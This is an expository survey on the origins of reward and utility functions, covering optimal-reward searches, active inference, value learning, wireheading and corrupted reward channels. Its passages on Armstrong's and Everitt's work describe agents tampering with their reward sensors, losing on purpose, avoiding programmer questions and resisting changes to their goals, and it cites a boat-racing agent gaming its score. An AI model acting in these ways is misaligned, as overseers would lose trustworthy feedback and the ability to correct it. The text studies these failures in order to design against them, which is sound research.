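*R* is the set of candidate reward functions and *P* is a distribution over environments. For each candidate *r*, a learning agent *A* acts in an environment *E* drawn from *P* and produces a history *h*, which the fitness function *F* scores.

In their first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The locations vary between lives, so each agent has to learn them. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it isn't hungry, and it is hungry again one step after eating. Drinking adds nothing to its fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step.

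Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a reward to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. It therefore penalised thirst by 0.04, although water has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on hunger also penalised thirst. A much larger penalty did worse, because agents drank so often that they neglected to eat.

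The second experiment had two boxes in place of the food and water. A closed box contained food, which escaped one step after the agent opened the box, so the agent had to eat at once. In one version, however, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Of the 54,000 reward functions searched, the best for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, which made opening boxes worthwhile in itself. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, while agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

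*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, gives a more extreme case. A worm lies at the end of one of three corridors, and the agent can't see it from anywhere else. Each time the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent plans with a model in which its current observation contains all the relevant information, so it keeps expecting worms where it found them before.

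The candidate rewards combined two features. The first equaled 1 when the agent had just eaten. The second equaled 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* was the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place, so it was larger for actions the agent hadn't taken there recently.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
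| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating ate far less than one that wandered at random. The agent with the best reward had the same faulty model, but its reward kept it moving from corridor to corridor. Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates rewards for play or exploration from rewards for food. All of these rewards only predict reproductive success, some more directly than others.

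### Rewards for limited agents

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, applies the same idea to engineering. The designer has one reward function, which measures how well the agent has done, and the agent has another, which guides its learning. If the search for the agent's function includes the designer's own, the best function found can't be worse than the designer's. It can be strictly better only if the agent is *bounded*, meaning that something prevents it from making full use of the designer's reward.

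In one experiment, an agent can eat worms, each worth 0.04 to the designer, or carry them uneaten to a pond and catch fish, each worth 1. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. With a lifetime between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but wouldn't have time to benefit. The best reward for such an agent strongly rewards eating worms and penalises eating fish, reversing the designer's preference. From 26,000 steps, the best reward favours fish and penalises eating worms, so that the agent doesn't eat its bait. An agent with the designer's values doesn't do better by fishing until its lifetime reaches about 40,000 steps, even if the designer shifts those values up or down to encourage exploration.

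An agent with no limits wouldn't benefit from a reward other than fitness. If it can always find the policy with the highest expected fitness, giving it fitness as its reward produces that policy, and no other reward can lead to a policy with higher expected fitness. Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who say that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants. They add that an agent without that understanding benefits from valuing eating and sex as well.

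The argument requires perfect understanding as well as unlimited computation. AIXI has unlimited computation, but its prior may still fit the house where it works poorly. A designer who knows that the supervisor rewards tidying could get AIXI out of its dock by giving it a bonus for leaving. The bonus would make up for a bad prior, just as the other rewards made up for a short life or a faulty model.

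A search for a reward function still needs a fitness function, a distribution of environments, a set of candidate rewards and a learning algorithm. The fitness function is a utility function over histories, so a designer who can't write down what a household wants from its robot can't write the fitness function either. If the designer leaves the houseplants out of the fitness function, the search will select a reward for watering them only if healthy plants help the robot achieve something else that the function counts.

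### Rewards from survival

Animals evolved without anyone writing a fitness function for them, and Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated a population that also has none. Their agents gain energy by eating and lose it by living and moving. Agents with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of the food it eats and the force it uses to move. A child inherits its parent's reward function with small random changes, then learns from scratch how to maximise it.

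The weights started near zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the weight on food was positive in nearly all agents and usually above 4, on a scale from −10 to 10. Kanagawa and Doya expected a negative weight on movement, since movement uses energy. It was slightly negative in three of the five runs, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for moving helps newborn agents find their first food, although it wastes energy later. In a smaller world with denser food, selection was weak and the weights changed little.

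Even in this simulation, people made many of the choices. Kanagawa and Doya decided that rewards could depend only on food and movement, and set the creatures' energy use so that the population survived. Doubling the basic energy needed to stay alive led to extinction in 90 per cent of runs. They built a world where only creatures that ate could leave descendants, though they didn't choose eating as the goal.

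*Homeostatic* theories put survival into the reward itself. In the psychologist Clark Hull's theory, an animal has needs such as hunger, and whatever reduces a need acts as a reward. A modern version by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014) measures the distance *D* between the body's current state and its ideal state, or *setpoint*. The reward for a step is the reduction in this distance. If a robot's setpoint is an 80 per cent charge, recharging from 50 to 80 per cent earns it 0.3, and running down to 50 again costs it 0.3. The discounted total is

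$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,(D_k-D_{k+1})=D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}D_k.$$

The starting distance is fixed, so the agent maximises its reward by keeping the later distances small. It can't increase its total reward by draining its battery on purpose, because the loss comes first and the later gain counts for less.

Bodily needs don't account for everything that animals find rewarding. Singh and colleagues describe hungry rats that explored new places instead of eating, and monkeys that pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. A learned association between exploring and food doesn't seem to explain this, because children explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn it, and animals continue to find exploration rewarding without further pairings with food. A homeostatic theory can add a setpoint for novelty, but somebody or something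 still has to determine which variables have setpoints, what the setpoints are, and how much a missing percentage point of charge matters compared with an extra degree of heat.

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue that homeostasis and evolution don't fully explain where rewards come from. Homeostatic theories explain rewards by setpoints, and evolution explains the setpoints. But evolution requires something that already maintains and copies itself, so it can't explain how the first such things arose. Curiosity and empowerment don't solve the problem either, since they "merely replace one human-designed objective with another".

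Hamidi and Deacon try to end this regress using thermodynamics. A candle flame is orderly, but it destroys the conditions for its own existence by burning its fuel. Deacon's theory of *autogenesis* describes two chemical processes that each keep the other from destroying itself in this way. In one, molecules speed up one another's production. In the other, some of the products assemble into a container. The container keeps the molecules together, and they supply the material to rebuild it when it breaks. The combined system can succeed or fail at persisting, and no outside observer has to set that standard.

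This may explain how the first goals arose, but it doesn't tell a designer what a robot should pursue. A robot that maintained itself perfectly might have no interest in toys. Hamidi and Deacon also concede that they haven't shown how such a process could produce evolution within a brain, and that the minimal agency they describe isn't enough to explain human agency.

They also argue that evolved goals violate the axioms behind the reward hypothesis. They say completeness fails because living things occupy different niches and nothing ranks grass against grasshoppers. However, completeness concerns a single agent's preferences, and a grasshopper can rank all its own options even if nobody can rank grasshoppers against grass. Their argument against independence is better, because an animal that must gather food without exceeding some level of risk faces the same kind of constraint as a robot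 that may break at most half a vase on average.

### Preferences as predictions

*Active inference*, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, has no separate reward. An agent has a model of how the world produces its observations and a prior over the outcomes it expects, and it acts to bring those outcomes about. A fish expects to be in water, so it swims back to deeper water when a wave leaves it in the shallows.

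In a common version, the agent predicts the outcomes *o* of each policy π and picks the policy with the highest score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\big]+I_{\pi}(s;o).$$

The theory's usual quantity, *expected free energy*, is this score with its sign reversed. The score's first term is high when the policy leads to outcomes that are probable under the prior *p̃*. The second is the information that the outcomes will give the agent about the hidden state *s* of the world. When the second term is the same for every policy, it doesn't affect the choice, and the logarithm of the prior is an ordinary utility function.

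A designer can also construct the prior from a utility function by making the probability of each outcome proportional to *e* raised to its utility. The supervisor gave toys in the cupboard a utility of 1, toys in a heap 0.7 and toys all over the floor 0. The probabilities are then about 0.47, 0.35 and 0.17, and their logarithms are −0.75, −1.05 and −1.75. Adding 1.75 to each logarithm gives back her utilities.

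The information term can change the decision. Suppose the robot can either put the toys in the cupboard with certainty or leave the tidying to the toddler, who produces the three outcomes with exactly the probabilities in the prior. Expected utility favors the first plan, at 1 against about 0.72. Under active inference, the first plan scores −0.75, with no information gain because the robot knows the result in advance. The second scores −1.03 for its outcomes but gains 1.03 in information when the robot sees the room. Its total is 0, so the robot chooses the second plan.

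If the designer multiplies all three utilities by ten before constructing the prior, the certain plan scores about −0.05 and the toddler's plan about −1.8, so the robot tidies. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, this multiplication would not affect the robot's choice. Here, the scale of the utilities determines how much tidiness the robot will give up for a unit of information, and the designer has to choose that scale.

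Hayashi and Takahashi argue that AIXI, too, minimises expected free energy. In the central step, they turn the value of each action into a probability, just as the example turned utilities into a prior, so that the most probable action is the one with the highest value. This is correct, but it works for any reward. A robot rewarded for making a mess would have a model under which making a mess was its most probable action.

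Critics argue that an agent that only wants to avoid surprises should find a dark, quiet room and stay there (the *dark-room problem*). Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that an animal's prior includes eating and moving about, so a long stay in a dark room would be surprising. Colin Klein argued in *What Do Predictive Coders Want?* (2018) that the problem remains serious, and that the theory might escape it only by becoming a highly idealised model that isn't literally true of real systems.

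The reply explains why an animal leaves the room, but only by building into the prior the preferences that a utility function would otherwise specify. Defenders can say that evolution supplied those preferences, but that raises the same questions as an evolved reward. Their case for the information term is stronger. The designer of a reward-based agent may have to add an exploration bonus by hand, whereas *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) derives the drive to gain information from the same objective as perception and action.

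The prior over outcomes also differs from a belief in that the designer must keep evidence from changing it if the robot is to go on tidying. If the robot finds toys on the floor every evening for a month, its beliefs about the room should change. But if its prior over outcomes changed in the same way, the robot would come to expect toys on the floor, an untidy room would no longer surprise it, and it would have less and less reason to tidy.

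## Can a Bayesian agent learn its utility function from experience?

A robot whose preferences never change with evidence will keep putting the toys away even after its supervisor explains that she likes them left out. A *value learner* treats the right utility function as unknown and updates its beliefs about it, much as AIXI updates its beliefs about the environment. Instead of writing one correct utility function, its designer has to decide what counts as evidence about it.

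### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for how probable each one is after any history. If *h* is the history so far, the agent's next action is

$$\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h'}P(h'\mid h,a)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h')\,U(h'),$$

where *h′* is a complete history that could follow. The outer sum averages over possible futures, and the inner sum averages over utility functions. Each future gets the weights that the agent would have at the end of that future, not the weights it has now.

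A forum post, *value learners and wireheading*, shows why this matters with a drone delivering a sandwich. The drone considers it equally likely that the customer is at home or at work, and it can ask which. A correct delivery is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking lowers the score by 0.1. If the drone scores the delivery with its current weights, both destinations are worth 0.5 whatever answer it gets, so asking would only lower its score to 0.4. If it uses its later weights, it expects 0.9 from asking, because it will then know which destination is right, and 0.5 from guessing.

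The inner sum depends only on the history *h′*, so it is a utility function over histories. The learner therefore acts exactly like an agent with that one function, just as Heinisch could replace Mennen's utility over programs with a utility over histories. Uncertainty about utility doesn't allow new kinds of behaviour. It helps only if the designer finds it easier to write the pool and the rule *P*(*U* | *h′*) than the combined function.

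Bayes' rule can't supply *P*(*U* | *h′*) by itself. Percepts can count against a hypothesis about the environment because it predicts them, but a utility function predicts no percepts on its own. For example, "the toys belong in the cupboard" is compatible with every possible camera image. The designer has to add an assumption about how the right utility function affects what the agent observes.

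For example, the designer might assume that the supervisor presses the button with probability 0.9 when the room is as she wants it and 0.1 when it isn't. The robot starts by giving equal weight to two utility functions, one that requires only a clear floor and one that requires the toys to be in the cupboard. It pushes the toys under the bed, and the supervisor doesn't press the button. The probability of no press was 0.1 under the first function and 0.9 under the second, so the weight of the second rises to 0.9. If the designer had instead assumed that she presses the button to complain, the robot would have concluded from the same observation that a clear floor was probably enough. The robot could consider both assumptions and learn which is right, but the designer would then have to specify what counts as evidence for each assumption.

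The designer also has to put the utility functions on a common scale, as with the rewards in Legg and Hutter's intelligence score, so that functions with larger values don't dominate.

Approximations create a different problem. Suppose the robot can plan only ten steps ahead. It now cares about steps 1 to 10, but after one step it will care about steps 2 to 11. By its present standard, its future self should look only nine steps ahead, then eight, and so on. It therefore has a reason to modify itself to do this, or to limit what its future self can do. The forum post concludes that the good properties of value learners are hard to keep in an agent that could run on a real computer.

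### Steering the learning process

An agent that can affect the evidence about its goals may try to learn goals that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this *motivated value selection*. His example is an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and gives each goal a probability of 0.5. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if the corresponding goal is right and 0 otherwise. It can also ask its programmers first and adopt whatever goal they name.

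If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will either bake a cake or cause three deaths, and it will then fully value whichever it does, for an average of (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, so it asks. An agent that mistakenly used its current weights would value the cake at 0.5 and the deaths at 1.5, for an average of 1, so it wouldn't ask.

Suppose the agent can predict that the programmers will say "cake". Asking is then worth only 1. If the agent's beliefs stay evenly split when it doesn't ask, not asking is still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question and causes three deaths. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would instead sacrifice some utility to hear the answer.

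A Bayesian agent can't behave like this about ordinary facts. Someone who knows that tomorrow's forecast will convince her of rain should already expect rain. Armstrong proposes the same requirement for values, which he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. For every utility function *u* and action *a*,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u\mid a)\big]=P(u).$$

The left side is the average probability that the agent will assign to *u* after it takes the action and sees the result. The agent can still learn, because an answer may move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, provided that the average remains 0.5. But if the agent knows what the answer will be, it must already believe that answer. In the example, it would bake the cake whether or not it asked.

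Armstrong then shows that this condition isn't strong enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of the easier option or one of the harder option, and will find out before it acts whether cakes or deaths are harder to make. If it doesn't ask the programmers which goal is right, it makes three of the easier option, for an expected utility of 1.5. If it does ask, it knows they will name the harder option, so it would make only one, for a utility of 1. It therefore doesn't ask. The condition still holds, because cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the harder option, so the average probability of each goal is 0.5 whether or not the agent asks.

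The stronger version applies the condition given any fact *h*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u\mid h,a)\big]=P(u\mid h).$$

If cakes turn out to be easier, the agent must now conclude that deaths are the right goal even if it hasn't asked, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question. Armstrong says he doesn't know how to design an agent that meets this condition, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

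His alternative is to compensate the agent for changes in its goal. When it switches from *u* to *v*, its new utility is *v*, minus the *v* it expects after the switch, plus the *u* it would have expected without the switch. If those expectations are 4 and 10, its new utility is *v* − 4 + 10, which it expects to equal 10. It therefore has no reason to prevent the change or to bring it about. But it also has no reason to learn, and it would give up anything it might value later for the slightest gain in its current utility.

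*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of learning process. In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1 under the doctor reward function.

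- The process is *riggable* if the child's choice of parent can change the average reward function that results. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can pick its goal by picking a parent.
- It is *unriggable* if no choice changes that average. This is the case if each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines the right goal and the child's question only reveals it. This is the case if the parents always agree.

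If the parents' answers are independent, the process is unriggable but still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the goal depends on which one the child asks.

An agent can exploit this gap in a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and it normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without changing sides, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. "White wins" and "black wins" each remain the goal with probability 0.5, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

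Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds, on average, if the set of possible environments is large enough. They also show that an agent with a riggable process may choose a policy that is certain to lower its reward under every reward function it is considering. They propose a counterfactual method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, the tidy-room robot could try to work out what the supervisor would have told it if it had stayed in its dock, since nothing it does later can change that. This method requires the designer to choose the default behaviour and the robot to predict a hypothetical conversation.

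*value learners and wireheading* describes a similar remedy, in which the agent predicts changes to its utility function with a model that leaves out the effects of its own actions. The post also suggests testing any design by asking whether pressing a magic button that rewrote people's brains would raise the agent's expected utility.

### Reward as evidence about utility

Everitt and Hutter apply value learning to an ordinary reward signal, which they call *value reinforcement learning*. The supervisor observes the state *s* of the room, and her utility function assigns it a number, the *inner reward*. The agent receives an *observed reward r* and doesn't see the inner reward. The two are equal unless something has interfered with the signal. If the robot has taped down its button, the observed reward is 1 whatever the inner reward is. To keep the mathematics simple, Everitt and Hutter have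 the agent take one action and receive one reward.

The agent has two sets of beliefs:

- *B* predicts what will happen. *B*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability of observing reward *r* there.
- *C* concerns the supervisor's utility function. It starts with a prior *C*(*u*). After the agent observes reward *r* in state *s*, it rules out every function that doesn't assign *r* to *s*, and rescales the weights of the rest.

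*C* also gives a probability for each reward. *C*(*r* | *s*) is the total prior weight of the functions that assign *r* to *s*. The value of an action is

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\Big[\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)\Big].$$

An agent that simply maximises this value behaves exactly like a reward maximiser. Once the agent has observed *r*, every remaining utility function assigns *r* to the state, so the sum in brackets, which is their average, is also *r*. The formula then becomes the expected observed reward. Treating the reward as evidence therefore doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that can choose what evidence it gets.

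In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that assigns −1 to losing and probability 1/3 to one that assigns 1 to losing. Both assign 0 to the neutral position. The agent can lose on purpose and make its sensor show a reward of 1. Only the second function assigns 1 to losing, so the agent would then be certain that the second function is the true one. This plan has a value of 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position, so the agent chooses it.

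*B* and *C* disagree about this plan. According to *B*, a reward of 1 is certain, because the agent knows what it has done to its sensor. According to *C*, losing deserves a reward of 1 with probability only 1/3. Everitt and Hutter use this disagreement to detect tampering. They call an action *consistency-preserving* if

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward *r* and every state *s* that the action might lead to. They assume that *B* and *C* agree in every state where the signal is intact, and that at least one consistency-preserving action is available. Their constrained agent picks the action with the highest value among those that pass this test.

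The theorem is that for this agent

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

To prove it, take any state the action might lead to and average the agent's later belief in *u* over the rewards it might observe:

$$\sum_r C(u\mid s,r)\,B(r\mid s)=C(u)\sum_r C(r\mid s,u)\,\frac{B(r\mid s)}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u)\sum_r C(r\mid s,u)=C(u).$$

The first step is Bayes' rule. In the second step, *B*(*r* | *s*) and *C*(*r* | *s*) cancel because the action is consistency-preserving. The last step holds because each utility function assigns exactly one reward to each state. Substituting this result into the formula for *V* gives the theorem.

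The value no longer depends on the observed reward, so the agent can't gain by changing it. In the chess example, losing with an intact sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position. The equation in the proof is a form of Armstrong's condition, applied to each state separately. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. You shouldn't conclude that there is milk in the fridge from deciding to open it, but you should once you see the milk.

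The agent only has to compare two probabilities, so the designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as tampering or find the sensor in the agent's model of the world. But the agent can't detect tampering that leaves those probabilities unchanged. If the two chess functions were equally likely, a faulty sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would pass the test, and the agent would learn the wrong function. (Everitt and Hutter say this swap also passes when the functions have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. By their definition it fails when the agent loses, since a reward of 1 then has a probability of 2/3 under *B* and 1/3 under *C*.) Everitt and Hutter reply that the agent has no incentive to tamper this way, and that tampering rarely happens by accident.

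They also tested the design in a small simulation. The world had 20 states, each combining one of five ordinary situations with one of four conditions of the reward signal: intact, reversed in sign, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. The simulation used seven possible rewards, from −3 to 3, and ten possible utility functions. The agent could move to any state. A reward maximiser always chose a state where the signal was stuck at 3. The constrained agent worked out the prior *C* to high precision from two states with an intact signal. Under most settings, the only actions that passed its test led to states with an intact signal. The simulation confirms the algebra, but with 20 states and a single choice it can't show whether the method would work in a real environment such as a house.

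### What the designer still has to supply

Everitt and Hutter compare four kinds of agent by how easy they are to control, whether they avoid wireheading and what the designer must specify. A reward maximiser is easy to control and the designer doesn't have to specify its goal, but it wireheads. An agent with a fixed utility function avoids wireheading but is hard to control, and the designer must specify the whole function. For value learners in general, both control and wireheading depend on the rule the designer must supply for the probability of each utility function after each observation. The constrained agent is easy to control and avoids wireheading, and its designer needs to supply only the prior *C*(*u*).

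This comparison somewhat favors the constrained agent, because its prior has to agree with *B* wherever the signal is intact. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to find such a prior in general but discuss three approaches.

The first is to start from *B* and derive *C*. The designer puts the agent in a few situations where the signal is certainly intact and checks what probability it assigns to each reward. If the agent assigns probability 1/3 to a reward of 1 for losing, the utility functions that assign 1 to losing must have a total weight of 1/3. Each situation adds more such equations, until only one prior fits. The number of situations must be at least the number of utility functions divided by the number of possible rewards. Two situations were enough in the simulation, but a million utility functions and a button with two settings would require at least 500,000.

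The second approach is to start from *C* and derive *B*, but then the designer must describe how every state of the world affects the reward signal. A designer who could do that wouldn't need the constraint, because they could tell the agent to maximise the inner reward directly. The third is to use two universal priors, one over computable environments and one over computable utility functions, and hope that they agree closely enough, though nobody knows how closely they would have to agree.

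A broad pool of utility functions also brings back a version of the original problem. It may include a function that assigns to each state whatever reward the agent observes there, whether or not the signal is intact. No observed reward can be evidence against this function, and an agent that believes it is correct should tape down its button. Everitt and Hutter suggest that its prior weight might be too small to matter, or that the pool could be limited to functions that don't depend on the state of the sensors. But excluding the other functions requires someone to identify the sensors in the agent's model, which the constraint was supposed to make unnecessary. Another suggestion is to score every small part of the agent's description of the world in the same way and add up the scores, so that the sensors contribute very little to the total. This suits a principal who cares about all parts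 of the world about equally.

The theorem covers only one action, so the agent never uses what it learns. An agent that acted repeatedly and always pursued its latest estimate of the utility function might resist learning, as Heinisch's robot had a reason to stop its programmers from changing its function. The constrained agent judges actions by its future beliefs, which is meant to avoid this, but Everitt and Hutter leave the extension to many steps for later work. They also leave open three problems that Soares raises in *The Value Learning Problem*: whether such an agent would accept correction, whether it would draw unforeseen conclusions from its training data, and whether it could find in its own model the things its goal refers to.

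Finally, the design assumes that the supervisor sees the true state and always gives the reward that her utility function assigns to it. If she sees a clear floor and presses the button while the toys are under the bed, the agent rules out every utility function that scores that state low, including her own.

### When the reward is corrupt

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering, faulty sensors and mistaken supervisors as a single problem. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the two may differ. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum observed reward. In a boat-racing game, a trained agent lost every race but scored about 20 per cent more than it would have by winning, because it went round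 in circles hitting the same targets.

They measure an agent's performance by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for its environment. They first prove an impossibility theorem. If any true rewards and any kind of corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy earns a true reward of 80 and the worst earns 10. In the mirror environment, a state's true reward of *r* becomes 1 − *r*, so 0.8 becomes 0.2, and the corruption changes so that all observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns a true reward of *G* in the first, it earns 100 − *G* in the second, where the best policy earns 90. Its regrets are therefore 80 − *G* and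 *G* − 10, which add up to 70, so at least one of them is 35 or more, which is half the worst possible regret in either environment.

A robot in this position can't know whether to trust the reward it gets in the shower. That reward may be corrupt, or the reward for tidying may be corrupt and its supervisor may really want it to stand in the shower.

An agent can fail badly even if it treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward and knows that corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues show this with an example in which at most two states are corrupt, many states have a high true reward, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Once the agent has visited every state, it settles in the one whose observed reward seems the best sign of a high true reward. But in some environment that fits everything it has seen, that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward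 of all. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the agent's regret can reach 0.99 per step. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show how often such an agent would fail. A prior that correctly identified the corrupt state as suspicious could avoid this failure, but somebody would have to supply it.

An agent can reduce the damage without further evidence by being less selective. A *quantilising* agent picks a state at random from all those whose observed reward is above some threshold, then stays there. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. Under the same favourable assumptions, with at most 0.1 per cent of states corrupt, its expected regret is no more than about 0.06 per step.

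Everitt and colleagues compared this agent with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, on a five-by-five grid. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The table shows the average true reward per step after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | Quantilising, threshold 0.8 |
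|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, however many goal tiles there were. The quantilising agent did much better on average, but its results varied widely from run to run.

An agent with richer evidence can solve the problem more completely. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so no other observation can show that a high reward there is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues consider *decoupled* reinforcement learning, in which the agent can also learn about one state while in another.

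Suppose there are two rooms, the true reward in each is 0 or 1, and at most one room corrupts what the agent observes. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first room and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. A decoupled agent can observe the rewards of both rooms from either one. If it observes 0 and 1 from both rooms, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise both rooms would be corrupt.

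If at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* different states. In the second case, most of the observations must be correct, so the agent can take a majority vote. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every state's reward can be observed in one of these two ways, the agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time, and its average regret per step then tends to zero. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent always knows which one it is in, and that the corruption in each state never changes. The last assumption fails if the agent can build its own delusion box.

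Stories can meet the condition, because an agent can hear them in many places and they can describe almost any situation. Careful human evaluations can also meet it when the agent receives them in a laboratory where its sensors are known to work. Watching a supervisor act is less reliable, because her actions mostly reveal the value of states that are easy to reach from the current one. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining several sources, and point out that people learn their values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

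This remedy works for errors that depend on where the agent is. Everitt and colleagues say that errors in the evaluations themselves, such as those of an irrational supervisor, probably need different assumptions. For example, a supervisor who never looks under the bed will give the same mistaken evaluation wherever the robot is, so a majority vote will confirm the mistake.

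## Can preferences be inferred from behaviour?

A supervisor who presses the reward button whenever the floor looks clear may put the toys in the cupboard when she tidies the room herself, so her behaviour can reveal a preference that her rewards don't. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from such behaviour by assuming that the person is pursuing that reward. The designer no longer has to write the reward function, but must specify how people turn their wishes into actions.

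### Rewards that would explain what someone does

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) begin with an observer who knows how every action changes the world and what a person does in every state. They ask which rewards would make that behaviour optimal.

Let *P* be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the person acts as she does, and let *P*ₐ be the same table if she took action *a* everywhere instead. *R* lists the reward of each state. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows, so *V* = *R* + γ*PV*, which gives *V* = (*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R*, where *I* is the identity matrix. As Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives step by step, her policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads on average to better states:

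$$(P-P_a)(I-\gamma P)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every action }a,$$

where every entry of the result must be at least zero.

Suppose someone chooses between an apple and a slice of cake every afternoon and always takes the apple. If the two states are having an apple and having cake, the inequalities require only that the reward for an apple be at least as high as the reward for cake, whatever the discount factor. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this condition, and so do 0 and −100. A reward of zero everywhere makes the left side of the inequalities zero, so it satisfies them in this problem and every other. It represents someone who doesn't care what happens, for whom any behaviour is optimal.

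Ng and Russell narrow the choice of rewards by looking for those under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Larger rewards would always increase the difference, so the method needs a cap, and lecture notes from Brown University (2024) add an optional penalty on the size of the rewards. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, a small penalty gives the apple 1 and the cake −1, while a large one gives both 0. The apparent dislike of cake in the first case and the apparent indifference in the second come from the penalty, not from anything the person showed.

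### A chooser who makes mistakes

If people always chose optimally, one slice of cake in a year of apples would refute every reward that ranked apples higher. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed a more forgiving version in 2007. The observer starts with a prior over reward functions and assumes that the person takes action *a* in state *s* with probability

$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_R(s,a')}}.$$

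*Q* is the value of taking the action and choosing optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliable the person is. She chooses at random when β is zero and almost always takes the best action when β is very large. For any positive β, serious mistakes are rarer than slight ones. An observer can then use Bayes' rule to treat each choice as evidence about *R*.

Suppose "likes apple" and "likes cake" start out equally probable, each with a utility gap of 1 between the two foods, and β is 1. Someone who likes apples takes one with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or 0.73, and someone who likes cake takes an apple with probability 0.27. The probability of "likes apple" rises to 0.73 after the person is seen choosing an apple once, and to 0.95 after three such choices in a row.

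A utility gap of 2 with β at 0.5 would give the same figures, so an observer can't infer from these choices how strongly she prefers apples without already knowing how reliable she is.

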